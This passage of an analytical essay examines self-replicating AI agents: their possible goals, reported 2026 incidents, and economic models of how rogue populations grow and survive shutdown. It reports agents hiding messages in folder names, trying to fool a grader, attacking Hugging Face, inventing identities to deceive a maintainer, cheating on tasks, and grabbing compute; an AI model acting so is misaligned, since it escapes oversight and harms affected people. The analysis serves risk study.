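The original agent had 13 descendants over four later generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Hu and Rong collected 17,214 of its posts from January to April, and all but 946 were replies to other accounts.

These agents are close to the self-funder described earlier, which earns money in order to make more copies. Their builders wrote the rule that they should copy themselves, and Hu and Rong attribute the agents' drive to survive to this programming, not to any fear of death. So a population of agents that exist to copy themselves doesn't require a malicious launcher or an accident in training. People will build them on purpose, out of curiosity or for business reasons. Phala promotes the project as evolution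 "toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It also rents the agents space on its own servers, so every surviving agent is a customer. An agent could serve both purposes even if its instructions mentioned neither.

Hu and Rong's term "sovereign" overstates the agents' independence. People can shut the agents down at will and keep having to rescue them, so they aren't rogue. The agents run in sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into, but the developers kept a kill switch. X can also suspend an agent's account, and it requires a verified phone number from accounts that post through its developer tools. Automated traders wiped out the first generation of agents by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared, and the developers then wrote patches to protect later generations.

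An earlier agent, Terminal of Truths, attracted substantial starting money without a rich launcher. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey created it as performance art. According to Hu and Rong, it asked for money on X and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. That would rent a single data-centre processor for about three to six years at one or two dollars an hour. A meme coin linked to the agent later reached a speculative valuation of $1 billion.

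In both cases, the money came from people who found the agent entertaining or hoped to resell a token at a profit, which is very different from finding paid work. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs. A launcher can easily give an agent the goal of earning money even if the agent is bad at it.

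### What training might leave in an escaped agent

*What goals will AIs have?* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) lists hypotheses about the goals that training might produce in Agent-3, a fictional AI model set in 2027. Developers train Agent-3 largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic process scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The hypotheses concern a model working inside its company, and their implications for an escaped copy are a separate question.

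The simplest hypothesis is that the model follows its written instructions. These include the developer's published principles and the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever is running the model. Anyone who steals the weights can write a new system prompt. A model like this would do what its launcher told it to, except where the developer's principles forbade it, so the mix of people launching agents would be a good guide to the population's goals. The model would also be unlikely to escape on its own, since developers don't instruct models to escape.

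The model might instead follow its developers' intentions, even where the written rules differ. No developer intends its model to work for thieves, so an escaped copy might refuse to work, or try to report its location. Kokotajlo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that training would instil intentions this well. A company has hundreds of employees who want somewhat different things, and the process that scores the model uses the written rules, which express what anyone wanted imperfectly.

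Training might also instil some rules and not others. A rule against threatening users can easily survive training because it almost never lowers a model's score. But a model that questions its tasks completes fewer of them, so a rule against helping with unethical schemes does lower the score. An escaped copy might therefore be polite and hard-working but ask few questions about what its work was for, which would suit nearly anyone who launched it.

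Another hypothesis is that the model pursues the score. If it pursues anything else, it will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will push it towards pursuing the score more. Kokotajlo and colleagues list several counterarguments. Conflicts between the score and the model's other goals may be rare, and training ends after a finite number of steps. Humans also learn from a kind of reward signal in the brain, yet most people don't devote their lives to it.

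How an escaped score-seeker behaved would depend on what it had learned. If it had learned to pursue the score itself, it would have a reason to take over the system that awards scores, and would gain nothing by moving to a rented server without one. If it had learned to do whatever would have scored well in training, it would keep acting as if it were being graded, and would copy itself only if copying seemed like something that would have scored well.

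The model might also learn to pursue a proxy, something that tended to accompany high scores in training. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese towards the top right. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the top-right corner. Money and computing power help with so many tasks that they could become proxies too, and the model would then pursue them for their own sake rather than only as instrumental goals.

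Of all the hypotheses, a general drive for resources gives an escaped agent the strongest reason to copy itself, because the agent would keep accumulating resources even with no use for them. The main objection is that this drive is quite a specific thing to learn, and training could produce many other proxies instead. An agent that had learned to increase score counters, another of the group's examples, might be distracted by any web page that had one.

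The last group of hypotheses covers other possible sources of goals. Before reinforcement learning, a model learns from a vast amount of text, including science fiction about AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues point to an experiment in which training a model on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) made it reward hack more. Similarly, a model trained on many stories about escaped AIs might act them out after escaping. A model might also reason its way to moral views that nobody gave it, as some people do.

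Three members of the group estimated how likely each hypothesis was to be a major part of the truth. Several hypotheses can be major parts at once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the model would pursue | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
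| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including instrumental goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| A mixture that depends on the situation | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A weighted balance of several goals | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The three worked on the same scenario, but their estimates for reward differ by a factor of ten. They come closest to agreeing that the model would pursue different goals in different situations. This possibility makes escaped agents harder to predict, because escaping changes the situation. A model might follow its developer's principles on company servers but do something else on a rented server, and tests on company servers wouldn't reveal it.

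A commenter on the post drew a distinction that the list leaves out, between "goals" that are outcomes to bring about and those that are more like virtues or habits, such as always being honest. An agent pursuing a slightly wrong outcome has a reason to gather resources for it, while an agent with a slightly wrong idea of honesty may behave badly but has no such reason. If training mostly produces habits, few escaped agents would copy themselves unless somebody told them to.

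### Fine-tuning that goes wrong

In Ånestrand's scenario, some agents turn destructive by fine-tuning away their own constraints. The best-known evidence that this could happen comes from Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not warning the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

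In a control experiment, the examples contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The broad hostility disappeared, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. It seems to have mattered that the original examples showed an assistant harming someone who trusted it.

Another result from Betley and colleagues counts against the accident Ånestrand describes. An agent trying to remove its constraints would probably train itself to comply with requests it used to refuse. Betley and colleagues compared their model with one that had received roughly this kind of training. The model trained to comply accepted more harmful requests but gave far fewer hostile answers to ordinary questions. By that comparison, an agent that trained itself to stop refusing scams would carry them out more obediently and still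 earn money for its launcher. Training on a log of its own successful frauds would be riskier, because the log would be full of examples of the agent deceiving people who trusted it. Even then, a model that gives hostile answers a fifth of the time is very different from one that steadily pursues a plan to attack power grids.

### What agents were pursuing in the 2026 incidents

Agents broke out of their assigned limits several times in 2026, most seriously in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their reasoning. Two METR researchers and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

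OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specific weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't allow a break-in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but agents that were stuck, often on impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave messages for one another as folder names in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

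Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they got the flag. According to METR, OpenAI wasn't running this check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how it worked.

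METR used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. Nearly all of them (97) mentioned the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 had a broader interest in login details or shared infrastructure, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely, and the model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The exact numbers are therefore doubtful, but the gap between the scorer and helping others is so large that the scorer was probably still among the top reasons. Nothing in the classification suggests that the agents were trying to earn money or to stay in operation for its own sake.

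The help that agents gave one another is harder to explain as an attempt to score well. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn something about the scorer. One agent that still had a very large budget worried about giving up its chance of success. Other agents urged it on, and it concluded that its own prospects were close to nil and that sacrificing itself was "rational". One researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases, which could explain this behavior, but METR didn't investigate whether it did. If so, helping the group was a learned goal that nobody had assigned for this task.

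Most of the agents understood that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them from joining it. Of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined, some perhaps only briefly. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that refused, saying the activity was malicious.

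A smaller incident followed at UK AISI between 25 and 28 July. UK AISI found that agents had acted against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of its hacking tests. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that one agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to trick a person into approving it. That person, who maintained the software, rejected the code, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. UK AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), describes all the attempts as unsuccessful.

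These agents were assigned a hacking challenge to solve, and nothing in the published accounts suggests they had any other aim. The tests also made misbehaviour easier. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the institute had disabled some safeguards, deliberately provided internet access, and not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Even so, the institute recorded no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs.

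METR had described a similar motive before either incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. According to Wiblin, the motive was to get more computing power to finish the task.

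80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to complete a task using GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, through an account that turned out to have no credit. Opus noted that only the outputs would be scored, so it found a free model online and used that instead. Agents cheat much more often when a task is very hard or impossible. On one difficult programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, far above the rates that companies report for their models in general. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

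### Two readings of the incidents

Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) quotes researchers who disagree about what these incidents mean. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". In his view, they communicated because training had rewarded them for it, and the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, also blamed negligence. He sits on an OpenAI advisory council, though his explanation is unflattering to the company.

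Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was more concerned that an agent willing to bend the rules for its task could start running on a cloud provider's hardware, outside its developer's control. It might pay for the service itself or run there without the paying customer noticing. The developer could no longer switch it off, and the agent could spread by hacking more machines or finding money.

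John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thought an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely soon. He said the fear would seem more realistic to him if there were evidence that these models could copy themselves to other systems. He added that today's smartest models need huge data centres. Palisade had already shown a small model copying itself across four machines, so his objection no longer applies to every model, but it still applies to the largest ones, which few computers outside data centres could run.

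Misra's explanation fits METR's findings well, since the agents pursued a score intensely, as one would expect from their training. The explanation is also compatible with Aguirre's worry, because a drive learned from reward can still operate on a server that the developer doesn't control. It is harder to say whether that drive would keep producing copies there once the original task was over.

### Would copying outlast the task?

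The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to think it wouldn't. One of the main coordinating agents assigned others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the benchmark. They found none, and the coordinating agent seemed to lose interest in the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply, even before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. The board had grown largely through seeding (the arrival of agents from outside), as OpenAI started new batches of agents that discovered it. A population that depends on seeding shrinks when the launches stop.

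The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves is also evidence that they weren't trying to survive. But they did try to preserve their work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. The project outlasted the agent that started it, although OpenAI, not the first agent, launched the successor.

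A task with an end can still keep an agent going indefinitely. An agent can never finish an impossible task, and many of these agents went to the board because their tasks were impossible. An agent may also be unable to tell that it has finished. These agents had the right answer within hours but kept working for days because of a check that didn't exist. An escaped agent would have no scorer to confirm its success. If its launcher had told it to recover a file that no longer existed, or to satisfy a client who had stopped replying, it would have a reason to keep its machines running for as long as it could pay for them. It might add more machines if it thought they would help.

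A launcher can produce the same persistence deliberately by assigning an open-ended goal like the freelancer's. An agent that has learned to pursue its task by any available means would then always have more to do. Agents that keep copying themselves for years are therefore more likely to have got their goal from a launcher than from a leftover training exercise. The main exception would be a model that had learned in training to seek resources for their own sake. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland estimate a probability between 50% and 80% that proxies play a prominent part, but that figure covers proxies of every kind, so their estimate for a drive to accumulate resources would presumably be lower.

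## How money and computing power favour some goals

An agent that keeps copying itself has to rent, buy or steal more and more computers. Ånestrand claims that money earners spread more efficiently than other agents. That claim therefore depends on how much of its income each kind of agent can spend on new copies.

### What a copy earns and what it costs

Suppose that an agent rents its computers and buys a new copy whenever it has saved enough. Its population then grows at the rate

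g = (r − c − x) / K

where r is one copy's income per day, c is its running cost per day, x is what it spends per day on its objective or sends to an owner, and K is the cost of setting up a new copy. The top line is what each copy saves in a day. Dividing by K gives the number of new copies that each existing copy can pay for in a day. The new copies earn money too, so growth compounds, and one copy becomes e^(gt) copies after t days. The formula ignores copies that somebody shuts down.

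In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split an agent's running cost into model use, outside tools, rented machines, transaction fees and work wasted on failed attempts. They say an agent funds itself once its expected revenue covers that total, and can reproduce once its savings exceed a "replication budget", which is roughly K.

This example uses r = $30, c = $20 and K = $100. The figures are invented, but the running cost is close to a real one. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day. The table shows what happens to a single agent depending on how much it spends or gives away.

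| x per day | Savings per copy per day | Growth per day | Doubling time | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | 10% | 7 days | 403 |
| $1 | $9 | 9% | 8 days | 221 |
| $5 | $5 | 5% | 14 days | 20 |
| $10 | $0 | 0% | never | 1 |

After 60 days, the agent that keeps everything has about 20 times as many copies as the one that pays an owner $5 a day. If two kinds of agent have the same income and costs, the ratio between their populations grows as e^(xt/K), where x is the difference in what they give away each day. Income and running costs cancel out, so paying $5 a day shrinks an agent's population relative to an equally well-paid rival's by the same factor whether both earn a lot or a little.

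Starting with a large majority doesn't protect the owner-paying agents for long. If 9,000 of them start alongside 1,000 independent agents that keep their earnings, the two groups are equal in size after about 44 days, and the independent agents are 69% of the total after 60 days. The money-earning agents Ånestrand describes mostly pay their launchers, but with these numbers the owner-paying majority would last about six weeks.

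The seven-day doubling time assumes that copies pool their savings, so no money sits idle. If each copy saves alone, it needs ten days to afford a new copy, so the population doubles every ten days, or every twenty if each copy pays an owner $5 a day. After 60 days, there would be 64 copies of the agent that pays no owner and 8 of the one that does, which is a smaller gap than with pooling but still a large one.

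Qu and colleagues describe three ways an agent's offspring might handle money. Each copy can keep its own wallet and all its revenue, all copies can share one wallet with the developer, or each copy can keep a private wallet and send the developer part of the surplus when the balance passes a threshold. The team expects the arrangements that pay the developer to appear early, because developers have an obvious reason to build them. Agents that pay the developer, which grow more slowly, would therefore probably come first, and the independent ones would have to overtake them.

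An owner can avoid slowing an agent's growth, though, by waiting to collect. Suppose two owners each launch one agent with the figures above. One takes $5 a day from every copy from the start and collects about $8,900 in 90 days. The other takes nothing for 60 days, then stops all growth and takes the full $10 a day from every copy, collecting about $121,000 by day 90. For the first two months, the patient owner's agents are indistinguishable from independent ones. An owner could also put the payments back into the population by launching more agents.

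Among agents that earn money, those that keep their earnings outgrow those that pay an owner, but only to the extent that owners withdraw money early and spend it on something else. Many owners probably would, for example because they expect the agents to be shut down soon or need the money for rent.

### Could agents with other goals keep up?

The same arithmetic seems to put any agent that spends time on something besides earning at a disadvantage. If the helper, the agent that gives people free advice, spends eight hours a day on advice and sixteen on paid work, it loses a third of its income. That is $10 a day, its entire profit, so it can't afford a single copy. Forgone income counts towards x just as payments do.

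But the helper could put off giving advice for 60 days, saving money and copying itself as a self-funder would, and then have all 403 copies give advice for eight hours a day. On the first day, they would give about 3,200 hours of advice, more than the helper would give in a year if it didn't wait.

The general idea is older than language models. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would be driven to protect themselves and acquire resources. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so a harmless goal gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. It also has reasons to acquire resources early, since it can use them for longer and rivals can't take what it already holds.

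In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He also proposed the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals because these help them achieve their final ones. Money and computing power are obvious candidates for a replicator's intermediate goals. If the thesis holds for a population of replicators, an able agent with almost any long-term goal would set x to zero at first, and money earners would lose their growth advantage.

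In his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar claim called the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he credits to Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, a utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can do everything the machine does until the end, when one makes happiness and the other makes paperclips. Applied to replicators, this would mean that the population keeps the mix of goals people launched it with as it grows.

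#### How much foresight this takes

The equation gives a rough measure of how long-term a goal has to be for copying to pay off. In the example, a new copy costs $100 and saves $10 a day, so it pays for itself after ten days. An agent whose job ends sooner has no financial reason to copy itself, though it might still want copies for extra labour or as spares. An essay in Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* gives a similar example, in which an AI that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

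Carlsmith adds that even if a goal gives an AI some reason to seek power, that reason may not be strong enough for it to try. The AI also has to weigh its chance of success, how bad failure would be, how much it dislikes the steps involved, and how satisfied it would be if it carried on as normal. He thinks many of the tasks people want AIs to do are too short to encourage large-scale resource gathering, though some, such as helping a company grow over five years, are long enough.

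Some long-lasting goals also can't be postponed. A military might want its agent to report every night, and a launcher who tells an agent to keep a banned website online wants the site up now. However clever these agents are, they must spend some of their money or computing power on these tasks every day, so they grow more slowly than agents that can wait.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow attacks the thesis more directly, using decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would choose. He finds some biases, for instance towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its own desires, but he doesn't think the odds that it will acquire resources are better than even. One reply is that instrumental convergence concerns getting into a better position to act later, and that a model without an action of that kind can't test it. I think this is mostly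 right for replicators, because an agent with a wallet can save now and spend later on nearly anything. Gallow's result is still a useful warning against reading "almost any goal" too literally, because many goals need only a little money.

There isn't much evidence that today's agents plan this far ahead. 80,000 Hours describes agents grabbing computing power to finish their current task, which is different from saving for two months. But a launcher who wants to spread a political message can plan for the agent by writing "earn money and make copies until March, then start posting" in the instructions. Following that plan is easier for the agent than coming up with it.

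#### When to stop saving

As long as an agent's copies double in number every week, it can do twice as much by waiting another week. If it wants to do as much as possible in the long run, it therefore has no reason to start on its real objective until growth slows. Until then, an observer would put it in the money-earning category. Even if Ånestrand's 70% correctly describes what agents are doing now, it could be quite wrong about what they will do next.

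Carlsmith thinks strategy stealing fails against what he calls "locust-like" values. A locust wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, so it would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Someone who wanted the galaxy for another purpose, even making paperclips, wouldn't. The self-funder is a mild example of a locust. Unlike the patient helper, it never starts giving advice, and it will spend its last dollar on a copy that barely pays for itself. These differences matter little until copies stop being very profitable.

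### When the computers are stolen

An agent that hijacks its computers pays no rent, so c falls close to zero. If it could still earn $30 a day on a stolen machine and everything else stayed the same, its daily savings would triple and its population would double every 2.3 days. But it may not need income, because a copy that can break into the next machine doesn't have to pay for it. The population's growth rate then depends on how many working copies each copy installs per day. If each copy tries ten machines a day and succeeds with one in fifty, the population grows by 20% a day, even if the agents have no money.

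Under these conditions, an agent's growth depends on its skill at breaking into computers, not on its money, so giving money away no longer slows it. That helps agents launched for espionage or sabotage, whose launchers would have chosen a model and tools for breaking into computers anyway. A state's sabotage agent uses the skills of its main job whenever it spreads, whereas a freelancing agent has to interrupt its paid work to spread.

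Air and colleagues think a deliberately launched worm also avoids barriers that an AI replicating on its own initiative would face.

Stolen computers vary greatly in value. An agent spread over hijacked television boxes, as in Anthropic's experiment, would run too slowly to do much paid work or hacking. Agents that both steal good machines and sell their work would probably grow fastest.

### What agents can earn so far

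Researchers described the cycle of earning and copying before anyone worked out its economics. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the Fudan group's second paper, traces the idea to May 2023, when Google DeepMind and other AI researchers proposed a "self-proliferation" threat model. In this model, an AI system earns revenue, acquires resources, copies and improves itself, and uses the larger fleet of agents to earn more. DeepMind's tests covered small parts of this cycle, such as installing a 7-billion-parameter model on a rented machine and having it answer a simple question.

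METR's "Rogue Replication Threat Model" (2024) was the first detailed account of how such a population might raise revenue and how large it might grow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, predicts that copies that make money more efficiently will outcompete and replace the others. In the growth equation, these copies differ in r rather than x.

Several of the obstacles have shrunk since 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* estimated that replication requires the ability to complete tasks that take a person weeks, and reported that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR had put the figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Sixteen hours is about two working days, which is still short of weeks, but the gap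 is much narrower than it was.

Agents can also pay for things more easily than before. An agent can't readily open a bank account because it has no legal identity, but it can use a cryptocurrency wallet, which requires only a key. Qu and colleagues list services that accept cryptocurrency for computing and access to language models. New payment systems, including Google's AP2, are meant to let software start payments without a person.

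Earning money is still the weak point. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects, on which Manus, a leading agent, completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. That result dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. They also say that no good benchmark measures revenue and cost together. An agent can finish a job and still lose money if it spends more on computing than the client pays.

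In one of their examples, a developer reported on LinkedIn that his agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That's about $29 a day, almost exactly the r in the invented example. If the agent had run all week at a dollar an hour, it would have cost $168 and cleared $32, which at K = $100 would pay for a copy about every three weeks. But this is a single self-reported week, and nobody knows if a second agent producing another 2,000 posts would have earned anything. In the test mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing.

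Qu and colleagues accept that this difficulty explains why fully self-supporting agents don't exist yet, but they argue that it will only delay such agents, because an agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything or all the time. It could specialise in one kind of job and switch its copies off when there was no work, so idle periods would cost almost nothing.

Until agents' income (r) reliably exceeds their costs (c), a population can grow only if outsiders pay for it, as they did for the Spore.fun agents and Terminal of Truths. The earliest selection may therefore favour entertaining agents over those that are good at work.

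### What happens when the market fills up

Exponential growth can't last. At 10% a day, a single copy would have a million descendants after 138 days, and running them would cost $20 million a day. Long before that, they would compete for the same jobs and the same victims, and income per copy would fall. The carrying capacity is the largest population that the available money, computers and weakly defended targets can support.

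Suppose the paid work and fraud open to replicators bring in $2 million a day in total, which the copies share equally. If each copy costs $20 a day to run, the market can support 100,000 copies that pay nothing to an owner. Copies that each pay an owner $5 a day need to earn $25, so the same market could support only 80,000 of them.

If both kinds compete in this market, the independent agents keep multiplying until income per copy drops to $20. At that income, every owner-paying copy loses $5 a day, so it uses up its savings and shuts down unless its owner agrees to take nothing. The owner-paying agents therefore disappear from a full market, whereas in a growing one they only grow more slowly than the independent agents.

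The argument from instrumental convergence also weakens at this point, because foresight helps agents with other goals keep up only while the market is expanding. The patient helper kept pace with the self-funder by postponing its advice until growth slowed. But growth slows because income has fallen towards running costs, which leaves the helper no surplus to spend on advice. It can live on its savings for a while or start giving advice before the market is full, but either way it falls behind agents whose only goal is to fund themselves.

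Greater skill or efficiency could protect them, and so could a subsidy. The calculation assumes that all copies are equally good at their work, which they won't be. An agent that pays its owner $5 a day but uses a model that is $10 a day cheaper to run will outlast an independent rival with the more expensive model. Differences in skill or efficiency can easily be larger than differences in x, especially when better models keep arriving. A state that wants 20,000 agents for cyberwarfare could subsidise them at $20 a day each, or about $146 million a year in total, whether or not they earned anything.

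The same calculation can be used to check Ånestrand's population figures. At the example's running cost, the 100,000 rogue AIs he gives for November 2026 would need $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. The 1.7 million he gives for mid-2027 would need about $12.4 billion a year, and probably much more, since he describes Agent-2 as a very large model. Agents that steal their computers would need less money, but blog posts still seem unlikely to earn enough to support a population of that size.

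Cheap copying would fill the market quickly. Much of K, the cost of making a copy, may be the reserve that a parent gives its offspring to live on until it finds work. In the example, $100 covers five days. A parent that gave each copy only one day's reserve could set K at $20, and its population would double in a day and a half if every copy found work on its first day. If only one in ten did, each surviving copy would have cost $200. The one-day reserve is therefore better than the five-day reserve only if more than one copy in five survives. An agent that is bad at protecting its money might prefer many poor offspring anyway, because a thief who emptied one wallet wouldn't get the money in the others.

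Qu and colleagues expect the saturation caused by replicating agents to lower human workers' wages for standardised digital work too, above all in entry-level and mid-level remote programming. A fall in these wages is also a fall in r, so the agents would reduce their own earnings as well.

### Honest work or crime

Qu and colleagues worry that an agent told only to maximise its revenue may discover that illegal or semi-legal work pays better, even if nobody designed it to break the law. Spam and phishing are existing examples. An agent can also try several frauds and refine the one that works. Training a model to respect the law should make this less likely, but the team doesn't expect such training to work perfectly under prolonged commercial pressure.

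In the equation, scruples reduce an agent's income. Carlsmith lists rules against lying and stealing among the things that might put agents with good values at a disadvantage. If honest work pays $30 a day and fraud pays $40, and the fraudsters save twice as much after expenses, their population doubles in three and a half days instead of seven.

A more optimistic argument is that most self-replicating agents would be ones we'd be glad to trade with. Fraud, blackmail, hacking and theft are a small part of the economy compared with voluntary trade. If that remains true, most of the money that could support a replicator would be payment for something useful.

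Saturation strengthens this argument. Agents would crowd into fraud while it paid best, lowering what each of them made from it until it paid no better than honest work. Once incomes were equal, the copies would be divided between the two in the same proportions as the money. If $1.8 million of the $2 million a day came from honest work, 90,000 of the 100,000 copies would be doing honest work.

The estimate of the honest share is weak because it should count only the part of the economy that a replicator can enter, which is far smaller than the whole. A freelancer has to satisfy nearly every client, often while proving who it is, whereas a scammer can fail with 999 people and make its money from the thousandth. An unreliable agent without identity documents is much better suited to scamming, so the first successful replicators may well be mostly criminal, even if later ones aren't.

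Another reply is that being useful slows an agent's growth. An agent that does a job properly spends more computing time on it than one that hands in work that only looks finished. All else being equal, an agent that has to be useful as well as survive will lose out to one that only has to survive. The size of this effect depends on whether customers check the work and remember who cheated them. If they do, agents have to do the work properly to earn an income.

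The most successful agent in this market would do honest work or commit fraud, whichever paid better, so it would never earn less than an agent that refused to do one of them. A mature population could then spend most of its time on useful work and still consist largely of agents that would rob a customer if that became more profitable. I find the optimistic argument fairly convincing about what most replicators would do on an ordinary day, but much less convincing as a reason to trust them.

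## How shutdown efforts and protection favour some goals

A population that funds new copies quickly can still die out if defenders remove them faster. A category's net growth rate is its copying rate minus its removal rate. Suppose money earners and saboteurs both add 10% a day, and defenders shut down 4% of the money earners and 12% of the saboteurs each day. The money earners then double in about 12 days, while the saboteurs halve in about 35.

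Defenders have limited time, so they have good reason to go after the most harmful agents first. They do this in Ånestrand's scenario, where many of those agents fail to conceal their activities and are soon shut down. The scenario is a story, so it isn't evidence, but it would be odd for real defenders to start with the least harmful agents.

Harm and visibility don't always go together, though. A blackout is obvious at once, but an agent launched for espionage can do serious harm for months before anyone notices it. The helper that gives free advice is harmless, and thousands of people know about it. Defenders can remove only the agents they find, so shutdown efforts are likely to reduce visible destruction much more than quiet theft of secrets.

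### The level of harm that spreads best

Biologists describe a similar trade-off in parasites. A parasite that takes more from its host can produce more offspring, but one that takes too much may kill the host before it spreads. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to AI personas that people pass around. For a self-replicating agent, the main disadvantage of doing harm is probably that it attracts defenders.

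A simple model shows how the trade-off works. Let h be the harm one copy does per day, on an arbitrary scale. Copies multiply at a rate of a√h, because theft and fraud bring in money and machines, but with diminishing returns, since an agent robs the easiest victims first. Removal happens at a rate of d₀ + kh. Here d₀ is the removal that would happen anyway, for instance when someone replaces an old computer, and k measures how strongly defenders respond to harm. Net growth is then

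g(h) = a√h − d₀ − kh

Growth is highest where a little more harm adds as much to removal as to copying, so a/(2√h) = k. The level of harm that maximises growth is therefore (a/2k)². With a = 0.2 and k = 0.1, this level is 1. If defenders respond twice as strongly, so that k = 0.2, it falls to 0.25. The table uses these invented values and sets d₀ at 0.02.

| Harm per copy (h) | Copying per day | Net growth per day, k = 0.1 | Net growth per day, k = 0.2 |
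|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −2% | −2% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.5% | 3% |
| 1 | 20% | 8% | −2% |
| 4 | 40% | −2% | −42% |

If equal numbers of agents start at harm levels of 0.25 and 1, then after 60 days the more harmful group is about 4.5 times as large as the less harmful one when k is 0.1. When k is 0.2, the less harmful group is about 20 times as large as the more harmful one.

The level of harm that gives the fastest growth doesn't depend on d₀, the rate of removal that hits every copy equally. Such removal shrinks the population but doesn't change which kind of agent grows fastest. The highest possible growth rate is a²/4k − d₀, so the population would shrink at every level of harm if general removal exceeded 10% a day when k is 0.1, or 5% a day when k is 0.2.

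Agents that want to destroy things fare worse in the model than thieves, because harm speeds up copying only when it brings in money or machines. Suppose two agents both steal at a level of 0.25, and one also commits sabotage that adds 0.75 and earns nothing. With k at 0.1, the thief's population grows by 5.5% a day and the saboteur's shrinks by 2%.

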